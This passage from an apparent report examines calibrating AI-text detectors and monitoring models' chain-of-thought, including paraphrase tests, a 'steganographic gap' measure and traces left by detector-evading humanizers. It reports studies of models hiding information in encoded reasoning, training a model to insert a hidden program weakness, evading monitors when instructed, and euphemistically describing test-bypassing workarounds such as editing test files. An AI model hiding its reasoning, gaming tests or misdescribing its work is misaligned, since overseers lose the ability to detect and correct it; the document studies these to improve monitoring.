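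Their results for Fast-DetectGPT also show why any such test should include results for the untouched human texts. At its original settings, the detector flagged 42% of government reports before any AI editing, 44% of the same reports after AI had polished 15% of the sentences, and 19% after AI had edited every sentence. Without the first figure, the 44% could be mistaken for a modest success. In all four kinds of document, the detector was less likely to flag the fully edited version than the human original.

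Human editing also changes detector scores. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) compared 135,389 manuscripts by non-native English speakers with versions corrected by professional editors. One of the researchers works for the editing company. Among manuscripts from before ChatGPT, editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's false-positive rate from 25.2% to 31.6% but lowered that of MAGE, a trained detector, from 16.7% to 7.6%. More editing generally meant a larger shift. Professional editing may therefore make an author more or less likely to be accused of using AI, depending on which detector the journal uses.

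### A threshold for each permitted change

An operator can find out most of this before using a detector on anyone:

1. Collect texts that people wrote without AI, and put copies through each permitted change with the tools that people really use.
2. Score them and record the false-positive rate for each change separately.
3. Put AI-composed texts through the same changes and record how many the detector catches.
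4. Where the false-positive rate is too high, set a higher threshold for that group. If the detector then catches too few texts to be useful, give no verdict for the group.

*How Short Is Too Short?* (Janga and Zhan, 2026) applies steps like these to groups of texts of different lengths, aiming for a false-positive rate of 5%. A Binoculars threshold set on 200-token passages flagged 29% of human passages of 10 tokens, because averages over a few words vary more. Separate thresholds brought the average false-positive rate back to 5% at every length, but Binoculars then caught only about 11% of machine passages at 10 tokens, compared with 59% at 200. The paper therefore has the operator choose a minimum detection rate, and the system gives no verdict at any length where the detector probably falls short of it. Only Binoculars at 200 tokens met a minimum of 50%, and no detector met a minimum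 of 80% at any length.

Their method ranks a new text among innocent texts from the same group:

p = (1 + number of innocent texts that score at least as high) / (1 + number of innocent texts)

The system flags the text if p is no larger than the chosen false-positive rate. If the new text resembles the innocent ones, this keeps false positives to that rate on average, whatever the shape of the score distribution.

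Each group needs many innocent texts. *IdeaLens* (2026) sets a threshold only where a group has enough of them to give at least 25 expected false positives. That takes 2,500 texts for a false positive rate of 1%, and 25,000 for 0.1%.

Suppose a university lets students use AI to polish their essays or translate them from another language, but not to compose them. It collects 2,500 innocent essays for each group and aims for a false-positive rate of 1% (both figures are invented).

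| Permitted change | Innocent essays flagged at 0.70 | Threshold for a 1% rate | AI-composed essays caught at that threshold, after the same change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.70 | 85% |
| Polishing | 6% | 0.82 | 64% |
| Translation | 9% | 0.93 | 12% |

Among 10,000 innocent essays, of which 3,000 are polished and 1,000 translated, a single threshold of 0.70 would produce 60 + 180 + 90 = 330 false flags. If the university requires a detection rate of at least 50%, it would give no verdict on translated essays, and separate thresholds for the other two groups would produce 60 + 30 = 90 false flags.

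Now a polished essay scores 0.75. Of the 2,500 innocent polished essays, 90 scored at least that high, so p is 91/2,501, or 3.6%, and the university doesn't flag the essay. If it had scored 0.85, only 14 innocent essays would have scored at least as high, p would be 0.6%, and the university would flag it. The 0.6% is a measure of how rarely innocent polished essays score that high. It is not the probability that this student is innocent, which also depends on how many students have AI write their essays.

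The university can measure an essay's length, but it often can't tell whether a student polished it. If it asks, a student who submitted an AI-written essay can claim whichever change has the highest threshold, or claim a translation and get no verdict. The safer choice is to ask for the original-language draft when a student says an essay is translated, and to use a threshold of 0.82 for all other essays, though this lets more unpolished AI essays through.

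Better thresholds can't rescue a group in which innocent and forbidden texts are nearly alike. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) proves that for any detector and any group of students,

FPR ≥ TPR − TV

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 if the group's writing is statistically identical to AI output to 1 if the two never overlap. The same reasoning applies to groups of texts. If innocent translated essays and translated AI essays are only 0.2 apart, a detector that flags 1% of the first can catch at most 21% of the second. Very short texts may be close to this limit. Zhou and Zhan (2026), in *CrisisFake*, tested 14 detector set-ups on social media posts about disasters and found AUROCs between 0.40 and 0.52, about what guessing would give.

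The measurements also go out of date. If the university calibrated on essays polished by one chatbot and its students switch to another, the 1% no longer holds. In the peer-review study, changing only the polishing model multiplied GPTZero's false-positive rate by seven.

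## When a model's written reasoning changes form

An AI developer that monitors its models' reasoning also has to repeat its measurements each time it trains a new model, because the new model may write its reasoning in a different style. The monitor would then receive a kind of text that the developer never tested it on, even though nobody had paraphrased or translated the reasoning.

### What the monitor reads

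A monitor that reads a model's reasoning often receives a record of its actions too, for example when judging whether the model tampered with the tests while repairing a faulty program. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) contrasts monitorability with faithfulness. Reasoning is monitorable if a monitor can detect a specified behaviour from it, and faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Faithfulness is much harder to check.

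The invented example below gives one step of reasoning in five forms. The model does the same thing in every row.

| Form | Text | What a monitor can still detect |
|---|---|---|
| Full sentences | I can't find the bug, so I'll change the test file until the tests pass. | The plan and the reason for it |
| Brief | No bug found. Edit test file. | The plan, if the monitor knows that the file was off limits |
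| Mixed languages | Can't find bug, 改测试文件. | The plan, if the monitor reads Chinese |
| Private shorthand | b? no. tf→ok. | Probably nothing |
| Summary | The model investigated the failing tests and resolved them. | Nothing |

### Why the form drifts

Training can shorten a model's reasoning without anyone thinking about the monitor. Developers have the model attempt many problems and reinforce whatever earned a high reward. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and each token of reasoning subtracts 0.001 points, because long reasoning is slow and expensive. A correct answer after 400 tokens earns 0.6 points, and one after 100 tokens earns 0.9. Over many rounds, the model drops whatever does not help it reach the answer, which may include the sentence that a monitor relies on. This change is benign because the reward has nothing to do with monitoring.

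A developer can also penalise particular content in the reasoning, such as any mention of tampering. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, warn that this pressures a model to hide a bad intention and keep the behaviour. Both kinds of training could produce the line "No bug found. Edit test file.", so the developer's record of what it rewarded is better evidence of the cause than the line itself.

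A reward for correct answers also doesn't depend on the language of the reasoning. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) found that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 occasionally switched to Chinese regardless of the user's language. A human reviewer who reads only English can't follow those passages, though a monitor that handles both languages may miss nothing.

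Shorthand is harder to deal with because it has no dictionary. A sample of GPT-5.5's reasoning in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) begins "We need answer multiple choice", which is clipped but easy to follow. Other reasoning is further from ordinary English. In a report on a group of misbehaving agents, OpenAI printed "plain-language interpretations" beside extracts from their reasoning. Davies and Bearman presume that readers would have struggled with the originals.

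Odd wording is a poor guide to whether a model is hiding something, because it can be a leftover from training, and a hidden message can look like normal prose. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) reproduce a strange passage by OpenAI's o3 and say that it could be harmless or an attempt at encoded reasoning. They cite Jose's *Reasoning models sometimes output illegible chains of thought* (2025) among the evidence that leading models use non-standard language.

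The text can also change after the model has written it. Developers often show users a summary and keep the original private. Davies and Bearman say they do this because competitors could train their own models on the original, and because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the answer leaves out. Both are good reasons, but an outside researcher who receives only summaries is partly monitoring the program that wrote them. Summaries also tend to be easy to read, which can give the false impression that the original reasoning is too. Davies and Bearman recommend giving qualified outsiders the original. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, has already received it from several developers under agreed terms.

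### Scores for legibility and coverage

Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind use a language model to score two properties of reasoning on a scale from 0 to 4. Legibility is whether the person who asked the question could follow the text. Coverage is whether the text contains all the steps that person would need to reach the same answer.

The researchers tested the scorer by damaging good reasoning in known ways. Encoding it in a cipher, swapping in nonsense words or switching languages every few words cut legibility to between 0 and 50% of the maximum. Removing steps lowered coverage but often left legibility high, because the remaining sentences still made sense.

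They then scored five models on hard questions in science, mathematics and visual puzzles.

| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

These scores are high, but they cover only questions that the models answered correctly. Emmons and colleagues left out wrong answers because confused reasoning in those cases may reflect a model's ability more than its openness. A monitor in daily use has to handle wrong answers too. The scores also describe how models write by default, and Emmons and colleagues say that resistance to deliberate evasion needs a separate test.

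A low score does not identify a cause. Reasoning written entirely in a language other than the user's gets 0 for legibility, even if it is clear and regardless of why the model switched. It can still get 4 for coverage if a translation would contain every step. Recording both scores at least lets an operator distinguish reasoning that needs translation from reasoning with missing steps.

All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and later evidence is less reassuring. Davies and Bearman reviewed what three leading developers had disclosed by mid-October 2026. They report that Google DeepMind describes the reasoning of Gemini 4 Argon as legible but harder to monitor than that of its earlier models. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. The developers define and measure legibility differently, so their figures do not show whose models are easiest to read.

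### How monitors do as reasoning gets shorter

Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published a set of tests in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) that measure the monitor's success directly. In each test a model performs a task, and a monitor answers a question to which the testers already know the answer. There are three types:

- The testers change something in the task, such as adding a hint, and the monitor has to say whether the change influenced the model's answer.
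- The task has only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs a certain theorem, and the monitor has to say which steps the model took.
- The testers can measure some property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task, and the monitor has to predict it.

The score is the share of positive cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases that it clears. A catch rate of 80% and a clearance rate of 90%, for example, give a score of 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears nothing.

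Guan and colleagues found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor. OpenAI saw the same pattern when it ran the tests on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, with the older GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. Monitors that could read the reasoning did much better than monitors that could see only the model's actions and answers. But Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's at most lengths.

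To find out why, OpenAI compared reasoning of equal length from the two models. If brevity fully explained the difference in scores, the difference should disappear. It mostly did for longer reasoning in three sets of tasks. OpenAI attributes most of the overall decline to Astra's shorter and sometimes empty reasoning. At its medium setting, Astra wrote far less than its predecessor and scored lower on almost every set.

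The length of the reasoning did not explain everything. In one set of health questions and one set of tasks involving destructive actions, the testers' changes shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning, even when long, seemed to justify those answers independently of the changes. In a set of coding tasks that cannot be solved honestly, Astra often described a workaround as ordinary tidying of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly described bypassing a rule. OpenAI calls Astra's wording "mildly euphemistic" and says it is not necessarily evidence of deliberate concealment. When the reasoning in those tasks was short, much of the difference came from where the monitor drew the line between suspicious and acceptable.

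Longer reasoning can also cause false alarms. In the same coding tasks, the monitor wrongly flagged some of GPT-5.6 Sol's honest work because the reasoning mentioned temporary hacks that the model later reversed. A model that did the same work but left those hacks out of its reasoning would have looked better to the monitor.

Another comparison suggests that the length of a model's reasoning only partly determines how monitorable it is. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) ran the public versions of these tests on DiffusionGemma, which refines many words at once, and on the corresponding Gemma model. DiffusionGemma wrote shorter reasoning in every test but was about as monitorable. The comparison doesn't cover cheating, because DiffusionGemma did not misbehave on the one public set of tasks designed to measure cheating.

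Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* quotes OpenAI's test finding that simply telling Astra a monitor was present could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately. An operator therefore can't assume that shorter reasoning is always a by-product of saving tokens. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can sometimes evade monitors when testers instruct it to, although OpenAI has seen no evidence of hidden messages in Astra's reasoning.

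### The paraphrase test

Reasoning could carry information in its exact wording. If a model wrote "large" whenever the answer was yes and "big" whenever it was no, a monitor could read every sentence and still miss the message. The paraphrase test looks for such codes by changing the wording and keeping the meaning:

1. Have the model answer a set of questions with its own reasoning, and record its accuracy.
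2. Have it answer the same questions without reasoning.
3. Have a second model paraphrase the reasoning from the first step.
4. Give the paraphrase to the first model, let it continue from there to an answer, and record its accuracy again.

Lanham and colleagues used this test in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) and concluded that the benefit of reasoning did not seem to come from its particular phrasing. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers still run such tests, along with tests for other kinds of unfaithful reasoning.

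The size of the fall means little until it is compared with how much the reasoning helped in the first place. If A is the accuracy with the original reasoning, N the accuracy with none and P the accuracy with the paraphrase, then

share of the benefit lost = (A − P) / (A − N)

The figures below are invented.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Original reasoning (A) | 80% | 80% |
| No reasoning (N) | 55% | 55% |
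| Paraphrased reasoning (P) | 79% | 62% |
| Share of the benefit lost | 1/25 = 4% | 18/25 = 72% |

The first model's loss could easily be due to chance. With 400 questions and independent runs, the difference between two accuracies near 80% typically varies by about 3 points, which is 11% of the benefit here. The second model's loss is far too large to be due to chance.

A worse answer after paraphrasing still doesn't prove that the second model was hiding anything. Suppose it was planning a delivery route and wrote "r3 blk, alt2 +4m", meaning that the third road is blocked and the second alternative adds four minutes. A paraphraser that can't interpret the notation might write "there are problems with the route, so consider alternatives". The model would then answer worse because the paraphrase left out the road number and the delay.

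To settle whether the paraphraser is at fault, the operator could run it on reasoning known to hide nothing, such as worked solutions by people who use similar notation. The operator would give the model these solutions and measure its accuracy before and after the paraphraser rewrites them. If accuracy falls from 80% to 63%, the paraphraser destroys 68% of the benefit of honest reasoning, and the 72% loss needs no further explanation. If accuracy falls only to 78%, the loss is 8%, and most of the 72% must come from something particular to the model's wording.

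Even then, that something may be a private shorthand. A person who has worked out the shorthand can write the notes out in full. If the model does as well with the full version as with the original, the information was in the meaning of the notes, which the paraphraser had failed to preserve.

### Codes that survive a paraphrase

The test can also miss a real code. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications and to signal in each summary whether the applicant was English or Welsh, without naming the nationality. The same model then read the summary and decided whether to grant the loan. In the artificial data they used, nationality always determined the correct decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only about 70% of the time. With the code intact, the model was right every time, so a fall in accuracy after paraphrasing suggested that the paraphrase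 had removed the code.

The experiments used six codes and two sets of instructions for the paraphraser. The mild instructions were adapted from ones used earlier on mathematical reasoning. The harsh ones told the paraphraser to disrupt formatting, word choice and sentence structure.

| Code | Accuracy after mild paraphrase | Accuracy after harsh paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Headings in capitals or lower case | 100% | 61% |
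| Numbered or bulleted lists | 96% | 74% |
| "Employment" or "job" | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive sentences | 50% | 52% |
| Neutral summary or sceptical memo | 100% | 95% |
| Favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | 100% | 100% |

The mild paraphrase removed only one code completely. The last two survived both versions because they are part of the summary's meaning, which a faithful paraphrase has to preserve.

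The harsh paraphrase removed more of the other codes, but it also changed facts. A language model compared 600 originals with their paraphrases and rated the content as damaged in 16% of the harsh versions and 3% of the mild ones. In one case, annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses of the same amount. In another, "12 years" became "a decade and a half".

Anwar and colleagues also ran the control. They paraphrased 2,000 summaries that contained no code and gave them to a model trained only on ordinary summaries. The harsh version lowered the model's accuracy from 69% to 66%. It also biased the model toward acceptance, because vague wording often hid an applicant's financial problems. Correct rejections dropped from 67% to 59%, while correct acceptances rose from 71% to 74%. An operator should therefore check the control separately for each kind of answer. Still, accuracy fell by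 only 3 points on uncoded summaries, compared with 39 points on summaries with coded headings, so most of the 39-point fall probably came from losing the code.

Anthropic has used a more elaborate version of the test, including on Claude Opus 4.6. The company takes correct reasoning from a model trained with reinforcement learning and has another model paraphrase it. It then trains two copies of the earlier base model, one on the originals and one on the paraphrases. If the copies perform equally well, Anthropic treats this as evidence that paraphrasing removed nothing important.

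Anwar and colleagues object that performance would also be equal if the code survived the paraphrase or if the base model never learned to read it. Unequal performance could mean that the paraphraser damaged honest content. The objection is sound, but their experiment, which planted simple codes in artificial loan summaries, shows only that these failures are possible. Codes that arise on their own during training could be less regular and easier to destroy. Mathematical reasoning also leaves less room than a loan summary for hiding a signal in the choice of facts.

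### Comparing two readers

Anwar and colleagues propose a measure that does not rely on a paraphraser. A hidden message is useful only to a reader that can decode it, so they compare how much the same text helps two models. The Receiver is suspected of using a code, and the Sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that does not have the code. Each model answers a set of questions with and without the text.

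Let R₁ and R₀ be the Receiver's accuracy with and without the text, and S₁ and S₀ the Sentinel's. The steganographic gap, named after the practice of hiding messages in innocent-looking material, is

gap = (R₁ − R₀) − (S₁ − S₀)

Dividing the gap by R₁ − R₀ gives the share of the text's benefit that only the Receiver gets. The formal definition uses the best performance each reader could achieve, and any measure of success can replace accuracy.

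Take the model that scores 80% with its reasoning and 55% without. Two invented Sentinels show how the measure works.

| Reader | Without the text | With the text | Gain | Gap | Share only the Receiver gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver | 55% | 80% | 25 points | – | – |
| Sentinel that can follow the text | 54% | 78% | 24 points | 1 point | 4% |
| Sentinel that mostly cannot | 54% | 60% | 6 points | 19 points | 76% |

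Subtracting each reader's accuracy without the text matters because one of them may simply know more about the subject.

In the first experiment, Anwar and colleagues showed the Receiver its own reasoning and showed the Sentinel a copy with some words in a simple cipher. As the share of ciphered words rose from none to all, the share of the benefit that only the Receiver got rose smoothly from 0 to 1. With a weaker Sentinel, the gaps were negative at first, because the Sentinel needed more help than the Receiver and so gained more from the text.

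The second experiment used models that had learned codewords for tracking a coin through a series of flips. One wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and another could also use "East" and "West". A Sentinel that had learned none of the codewords missed 92% of the benefit of the four-word code, compared with 29% for a Sentinel trained on the two-word code. In a further test on the two-word code, when Sentinels spent longer reasoning about the text, they missed less of the benefit and more often worked out what "Sun" and "Moon" meant.

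The researchers also trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher while it inserted a hidden weakness into a program. The gap grew with more training for every Sentinel they tried. When a model instead learned to signal a loan decision through the positive or negative tone of a summary, the gap was not positive. Both readers chose correctly about 88% of the time, so the signal was indirect but not hidden.

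All six loan codes from the paraphrase experiment, including the two that no paraphrase removed, produced gaps of 27 to 52 points. Here Anwar and colleagues calculated the gap by subtracting the Sentinel's accuracy from the Receiver's. The largest gap, for the coded headings, was partly a false alarm. Those summaries were longer and more hesitant than the ones the Sentinel had trained on, and it approved nearly every loan as a result. When the Sentinel rewrote each summary in its own style before assessing it, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%, which cut the gap from 52 points to about 35. An unfamiliar but innocent style could inflate the gap in the same way.

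### What the gap requires in advance

The operator has to choose a question with known answers, and that choice determines what the measure can detect. Anwar and colleagues encrypted the words in some mathematical reasoning but left the digits unchanged. The gap was large when the question was whether the reasoning mentioned being tested, but it stayed near zero for the solution to the math problem, because the digits were enough to work that out. A developer that tests only for correct answers could therefore miss a message about something else.

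The operator also needs a Sentinel about as capable as the Receiver, and must get both to perform as well as they can. The measured gap will be too large if the Sentinel is badly instructed and too small if the Receiver underperforms. The operator must be able to give both the same text in a setting where their answers do no harm. The message must also affect those answers immediately, because the test would miss an instruction that the Receiver acts on a month later.

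Most of this is feasible for ordinary reasoning text, and unlike older ways of finding hidden messages, the method doesn't require a definition of normal reasoning. But Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that a gap cannot show whether the information was hidden on purpose or the Sentinel was merely a weaker reader. They suggest trying several Sentinels of different ability, since a gap that persists with very capable ones is stronger evidence of a code. Such a gap could also come from a shorthand that arose by accident, because the measure counts both as information that outsiders can't use.

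### Monitors that change their verdict

A monitor can also fail on a rewrite that everyone agrees is harmless. *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for programs that judge whether reasoning is faithful. The verdict should stay the same when a rewrite doesn't affect whether the reasoning is faithful, and it should change when the rewrite does. The second condition is necessary because a program that called all reasoning faithful would meet the first.

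A highly accurate monitor can still change its verdict when a text is paraphrased. Suppose a monitor's score depends slightly on length, and a paraphrase moves the score up or down by 0.05 with equal probability. If 20% of texts score within 0.05 of the threshold, half of those will cross it, so 10% of all verdicts will change. AUROC measures how well the monitor ranks texts overall, not how many score that close to the threshold.

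Mohammad and colleagues tested six programs on almost 15,000 pieces of reasoning, derived from 750 questions. One of the programs was their own, also called SIFT, which examines the model's internal activity as it writes. They trained it to give stable verdicts across several kinds of change. The table shows how often the verdict changed when it should have stayed the same.

| Change | Five existing programs | SIFT |
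|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 29–36% | 8% |
| Reordering independent steps | 6–9% | 0% |
| Translation | 23–29% | 14% |
| A different model family | 31–39% | 18% |

SIFT gave no verdict on 51% of the texts, which makes it look better in the comparison. When Mohammad and colleagues made it answer 70% of them and compared it with an average of four copies of an existing program, they found no statistically significant difference on their combined score. An operator who has to judge every text may spend less by averaging several copies of the existing program.

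Two of the headline figures do not match the detailed results. Mohammad and colleagues attribute over 80% of the instability to random variation between training runs and the rest to the changes in the text. Their breakdown supports this for only one of the six programs, and random variation accounts for about 30% or less in the other five. They also give SIFT a combined score of 0.72, but their formula multiplies by the share of texts judged, so a program that judged 49% of them could not score above 0.49. The two conditions are useful whatever the correct figures are.

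Both conditions depend on knowing what a change did. Mohammad and colleagues treat paraphrase, translation and reordering as benign, and they checked that the faithfulness label stayed the same in each pair they counted. They warn that the model's underlying computation could still have changed. If translating a question makes a model solve it differently, a changed verdict may be correct, and the table would then overstate the program's errors.

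The same caution applies to a monitor that looks for tampering. If "I'll change the test file until the tests pass" is paraphrased as "I'll edit the tests so that they pass", the monitor should still flag it. If the paraphrase is "I'll get the tests to pass", it omits the plan to edit the tests, and the monitor is correct to drop the flag. An operator who had listed every paraphrase as harmless would wrongly count the dropped flag as a monitor error.

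## Looking for signs that a rewrite was aimed at the monitor

The assistant and the consultant in Lyon can produce identical pages because they used the same tools. Many people who want to get past a monitor use other tools, such as humanizers, which are built to choose words that lower a detector's score, even if the text reads worse. Someone rewriting for a reader chooses words that the reader will find clearer. If these goals produce different texts, laundering may leave traces that ordinary rewriting does not.

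To use such a trace, an operator needs to know how often it appears in laundered texts and in texts that people rewrote for innocent reasons. An odd synonym found in 60% of humanized texts would be useful evidence if it appeared in only 2% of ordinary paraphrases, but worthless if it appeared in 60% of them. Published studies mostly report only the rate for humanized texts. Hidden characters are one candidate trace, though they also have the innocent sources already described. The others are in a text's style, facts, fluency and scores.

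### Styles that rewriting tools leave behind

A rewriting tool leaves its own stylistic patterns in a text. In *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025) had language models write Reddit comments, then ran them through several rewriting tools. They scored the results with two probability-based detectors and with StyleDetect, which compares a text's style with 100 examples from the original model. StyleDetect uses a program trained to recognise the same author across different topics. The table gives each detector's AUROC for distinguishing the machine-written comments from human ones.

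| Machine-written comments | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars | StyleDetect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not rewritten | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Paraphrased by GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| Paraphrased by DIPPER | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Rewritten by TinyStyler to imitate a person's style | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.87 |

TinyStyler hid the original model's style better than the other tools, but it made the comments much easier for Binoculars to detect. Rivera Soto and colleagues attribute the easier detection to statistical quirks the tool introduced.

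Instructions to sound human can also make text easier to detect. Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, took 200 ChatGPT answers from each of two collections and had a small language model rewrite them lightly to seem less like AI. AUROC rose in nine of the ten combinations of detector and collection. Baidya and colleagues write that it never fell, but their results include one drop, from 0.99 to 0.95. They think the small model added patterns of its own.

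Neither experiment rewrote the human texts used for comparison, so the added patterns may show only that a text was rewritten. When Shill and Nandi translated machine texts into another language and back, RADAR's AUROC rose from 0.921 to 0.956, but it fell to 0.554 when they translated the human texts too. Any trace of this kind should therefore be compared with human text put through the same tool. If the trace appears there too, it shows only that the tool was used.

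A humanizer's style can also resemble that of an innocent rewrite. Karr and colleagues ran 2,568 abstracts, a quarter of them published originals and the rest AI rewrites, through the humanizer Undetectable AI. Average length rose from 180 to 229 words, while the share of long words fell from 18.4% to 13.8% and that of academic vocabulary from 15.7% to 12.1%. A researcher who asks a chatbot to explain an abstract to lay readers would probably also get longer text with simpler words. An operator would have to compare humanized abstracts with plain-language versions of the same abstracts before treating simple vocabulary as a warning sign.

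### Altered facts and quotations

Someone who rewrites a report for a reader usually wants its figures to stay correct, while a tool built to lower a score might change them. In *Humanized but Still True?*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) checked this for 11 commercial humanizers. They used the October 2026 results of a public leaderboard, which had put 33 AI-written texts through every tool. For each text, a program listed the numbers, dates, names of people and organisations, and quoted passages of at least three words, then checked whether each item survived the rewrite. Numbers only had to keep their value, so "1,900 million" could replace "1.9 billion", but quoted passages had to reappear word for word.

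Twenty of the 33 texts contained at least one such item. The table compares the least and most damaging tools on each measure.

| Altered or missing | Least damaging tool | Most damaging tool |
|---|---|---|
| Texts with at least one altered item | 7 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Texts with an altered number or name | 2 of 19 | 11 of 19 |
| Numbers and dates | 2 of 56 | 13 of 56 |
| Names | 0 of 23 | 8 of 23 |
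| Quoted passages | 11 of 15 | 15 of 15 |

The quotation figures look worse than they are. Only six of the 15 passages were statements by named people. Most of the others were sample phrases, such as lines for asking a manager for a promotion, and rewording those does not make a text false. The checking program also makes mistakes. A separate AI system reviewed 20 pairs of texts and agreed with 26 of the program's 31 flags, but no person checked either set of judgments.

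Wang and colleagues did not run ordinary rewriting tools on the same texts, so their audit can't show whether humanizers damage facts more than other tools do. Ordinary paraphrase can also damage facts, as it did in the loan experiment. The audit gives some reason to doubt that aiming at a detector causes the damage, and some of the humanizers may just be bad at rewriting. The two that evaded detectors least still altered items in 55% and 45% of the texts, and across all 11 tools Wang and colleagues found no reliable relation between evasion and accuracy.

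A tester could easily add the missing control by asking a chatbot to shorten the same 33 texts, put them into plain language, or translate them into another language and back, then running the same checking program on the results. Honest editors have little reason to change a date or reword a named person's statement, so until someone runs this test, those changes are better candidates for signs of evasion than a reworded sample phrase.

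A careful humanizer would also escape notice. Wang and colleagues tested four versions of an open humanizer on 90 passages based on US federal agency text. It altered at least one item in only 12% to 19% of the passages and lost at most 2.8% of the numbers, but it reworded at least 12 of the 18 quotations despite instructions to keep them. Checking for such changes requires the original text, which many operators lack. They can still look up a quotation in its published source, but a careless writer may have misquoted it, or a chatbot may have invented it before the rewrite.

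### Clumsy humanizers and fluent ones

Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025), in *DAMAGE*, reviewed 19 humanizers and paraphrasers by hand and found that some left obvious errors in the text. One inserted an invented citation, and another put a row of question marks in the middle of a sentence. The researchers sorted the tools into three tiers by fluency and faithfulness to the original, then had GPT-4o compare 25 samples from each tool with the originals and choose the more fluent version. All three researchers work for Pangram Labs, which sells a detector and benefits if customers believe that humanizers write badly and that its product catches them.

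| Tier | Tools | Share of comparisons won by the rewritten text |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 8, including Grammarly, QuillBot and DIPPER | 26.0% |
| Middle | 4 | 14.7% |
| Worst | 7, including Undetectable AI | 2.7% |

If the rewritten texts had been as fluent as the originals, they would have won about half the comparisons. Even the best tier fell well short of that, but it contains all three paraphrasers and five humanizers, so poor fluency can help identify only the bad humanizers. Many people also write clumsy English for innocent reasons, especially in a second language. Without control groups of unassisted essays by language learners and ordinary machine translations, a university could end up investigating foreign students because of their grammar.

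Fluency also doesn't reliably indicate whether a tool preserves facts. Masrour and colleagues put HIX Bypass and WriteHuman in their worst tier. In the later audit by Wang and colleagues, WriteHuman altered a number or name in the most texts of any tool, and HIX Bypass in the fewest. The makers may have changed their products between the two studies, which would make any fixed description of how a humanizer edits text unreliable.

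Masrour and colleagues also trained a detector on humanized text. They humanized both human and AI essays and kept the original labels, so that the detector would learn to ignore the humanizer and judge who wrote the original text. At a threshold that flagged 5% of human essays, it caught 98% of humanized AI essays, compared with 60% for GPTZero and 28% for Binoculars. But those human essays had not been humanized, so the 5% does not measure how often the detector would flag people who humanized their own work. The 98% also does not carry over to later tools, since a 2026 version of Pangram missed nearly all the humanized AI abstracts in the study by Karr and colleagues.

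### Scores just below a known threshold

When writers know the threshold, their scores may show that they reacted to it. Suppose a university announces that it will investigate any essay its detector scores as at least 20% AI-written. To avoid an investigation, students can revise until their score is just under 20%. Zheng (2026), in *Does It Appear Less AI-Generated?*, showed that software can rewrite a document to reach a chosen score. When the target was 30%, the scores of 50 long Chinese documents averaged 30.5%.

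These are invented counts of essays from two years with the same number of students.

| Detector score | Year before the announcement | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| 10–14% | 60 | 60 |
| 15–19% | 50 | 87 |
| 20–24% | 42 | 10 |
| 25–29% | 36 | 31 |

The 37 extra essays just under the threshold, and the shortage just above it, strongly suggest that students adjusted their work to the rule. The comparison with the earlier year is necessary because some essays will always score between 15% and 19%. The table doesn't show which of the 87 students adjusted their work. If the two years are otherwise alike, about 50 of them would have scored in that range anyway, so a score of 19% on one essay is almost no evidence against its author.

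Honest students can also produce this pattern. To Vima's *students are humanizing their writing by putting it through ai* describes a student at Fordham University who runs all her papers through AI detectors. If a student like her reworded her own flagged sentences until the score dropped, she would join the group just below the threshold. Zheng notes that some Chinese universities screen theses with commercial detectors whose providers also sell rewriting to lower the scores. A student who wrote a thesis unaided but scored above the limit could pay the company that flagged it to lower the score. A university could check how common this is by looking at essays whose drafts show that students wrote them without AI. If those essays also cluster just below the threshold, the cluster does not distinguish honest students from others.

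Rewriting could also move scores close to a threshold by accident. Baidya and colleagues believe this happened after a second, heavier round of rewriting, with scores drifting towards their cut-off of 0.5, but few texts appear to have scored near it. In all ten tests, the average score of the rewritten AI texts was within 0.015 of the share of texts flagged, which is what would happen if nearly every text scored close to either 0 or 1. In one test, the detector flagged 87.0% of the texts and the average score was 0.870.

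### Scores that fall on one monitor and not another

A rewrite aimed at one monitor may still be caught by another. Rivera Soto and colleagues tested comments from models trained to get human-like scores from Fast-DetectGPT. The training lowered Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC from 0.65 to 0.35 and Binoculars' from 0.66 to 0.34, while StyleDetect's stayed at 0.96. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the machine comments usually scored as more human than the real human ones. A text that one monitor rates as extremely human and another as almost certainly AI might therefore come from a model trained this way.

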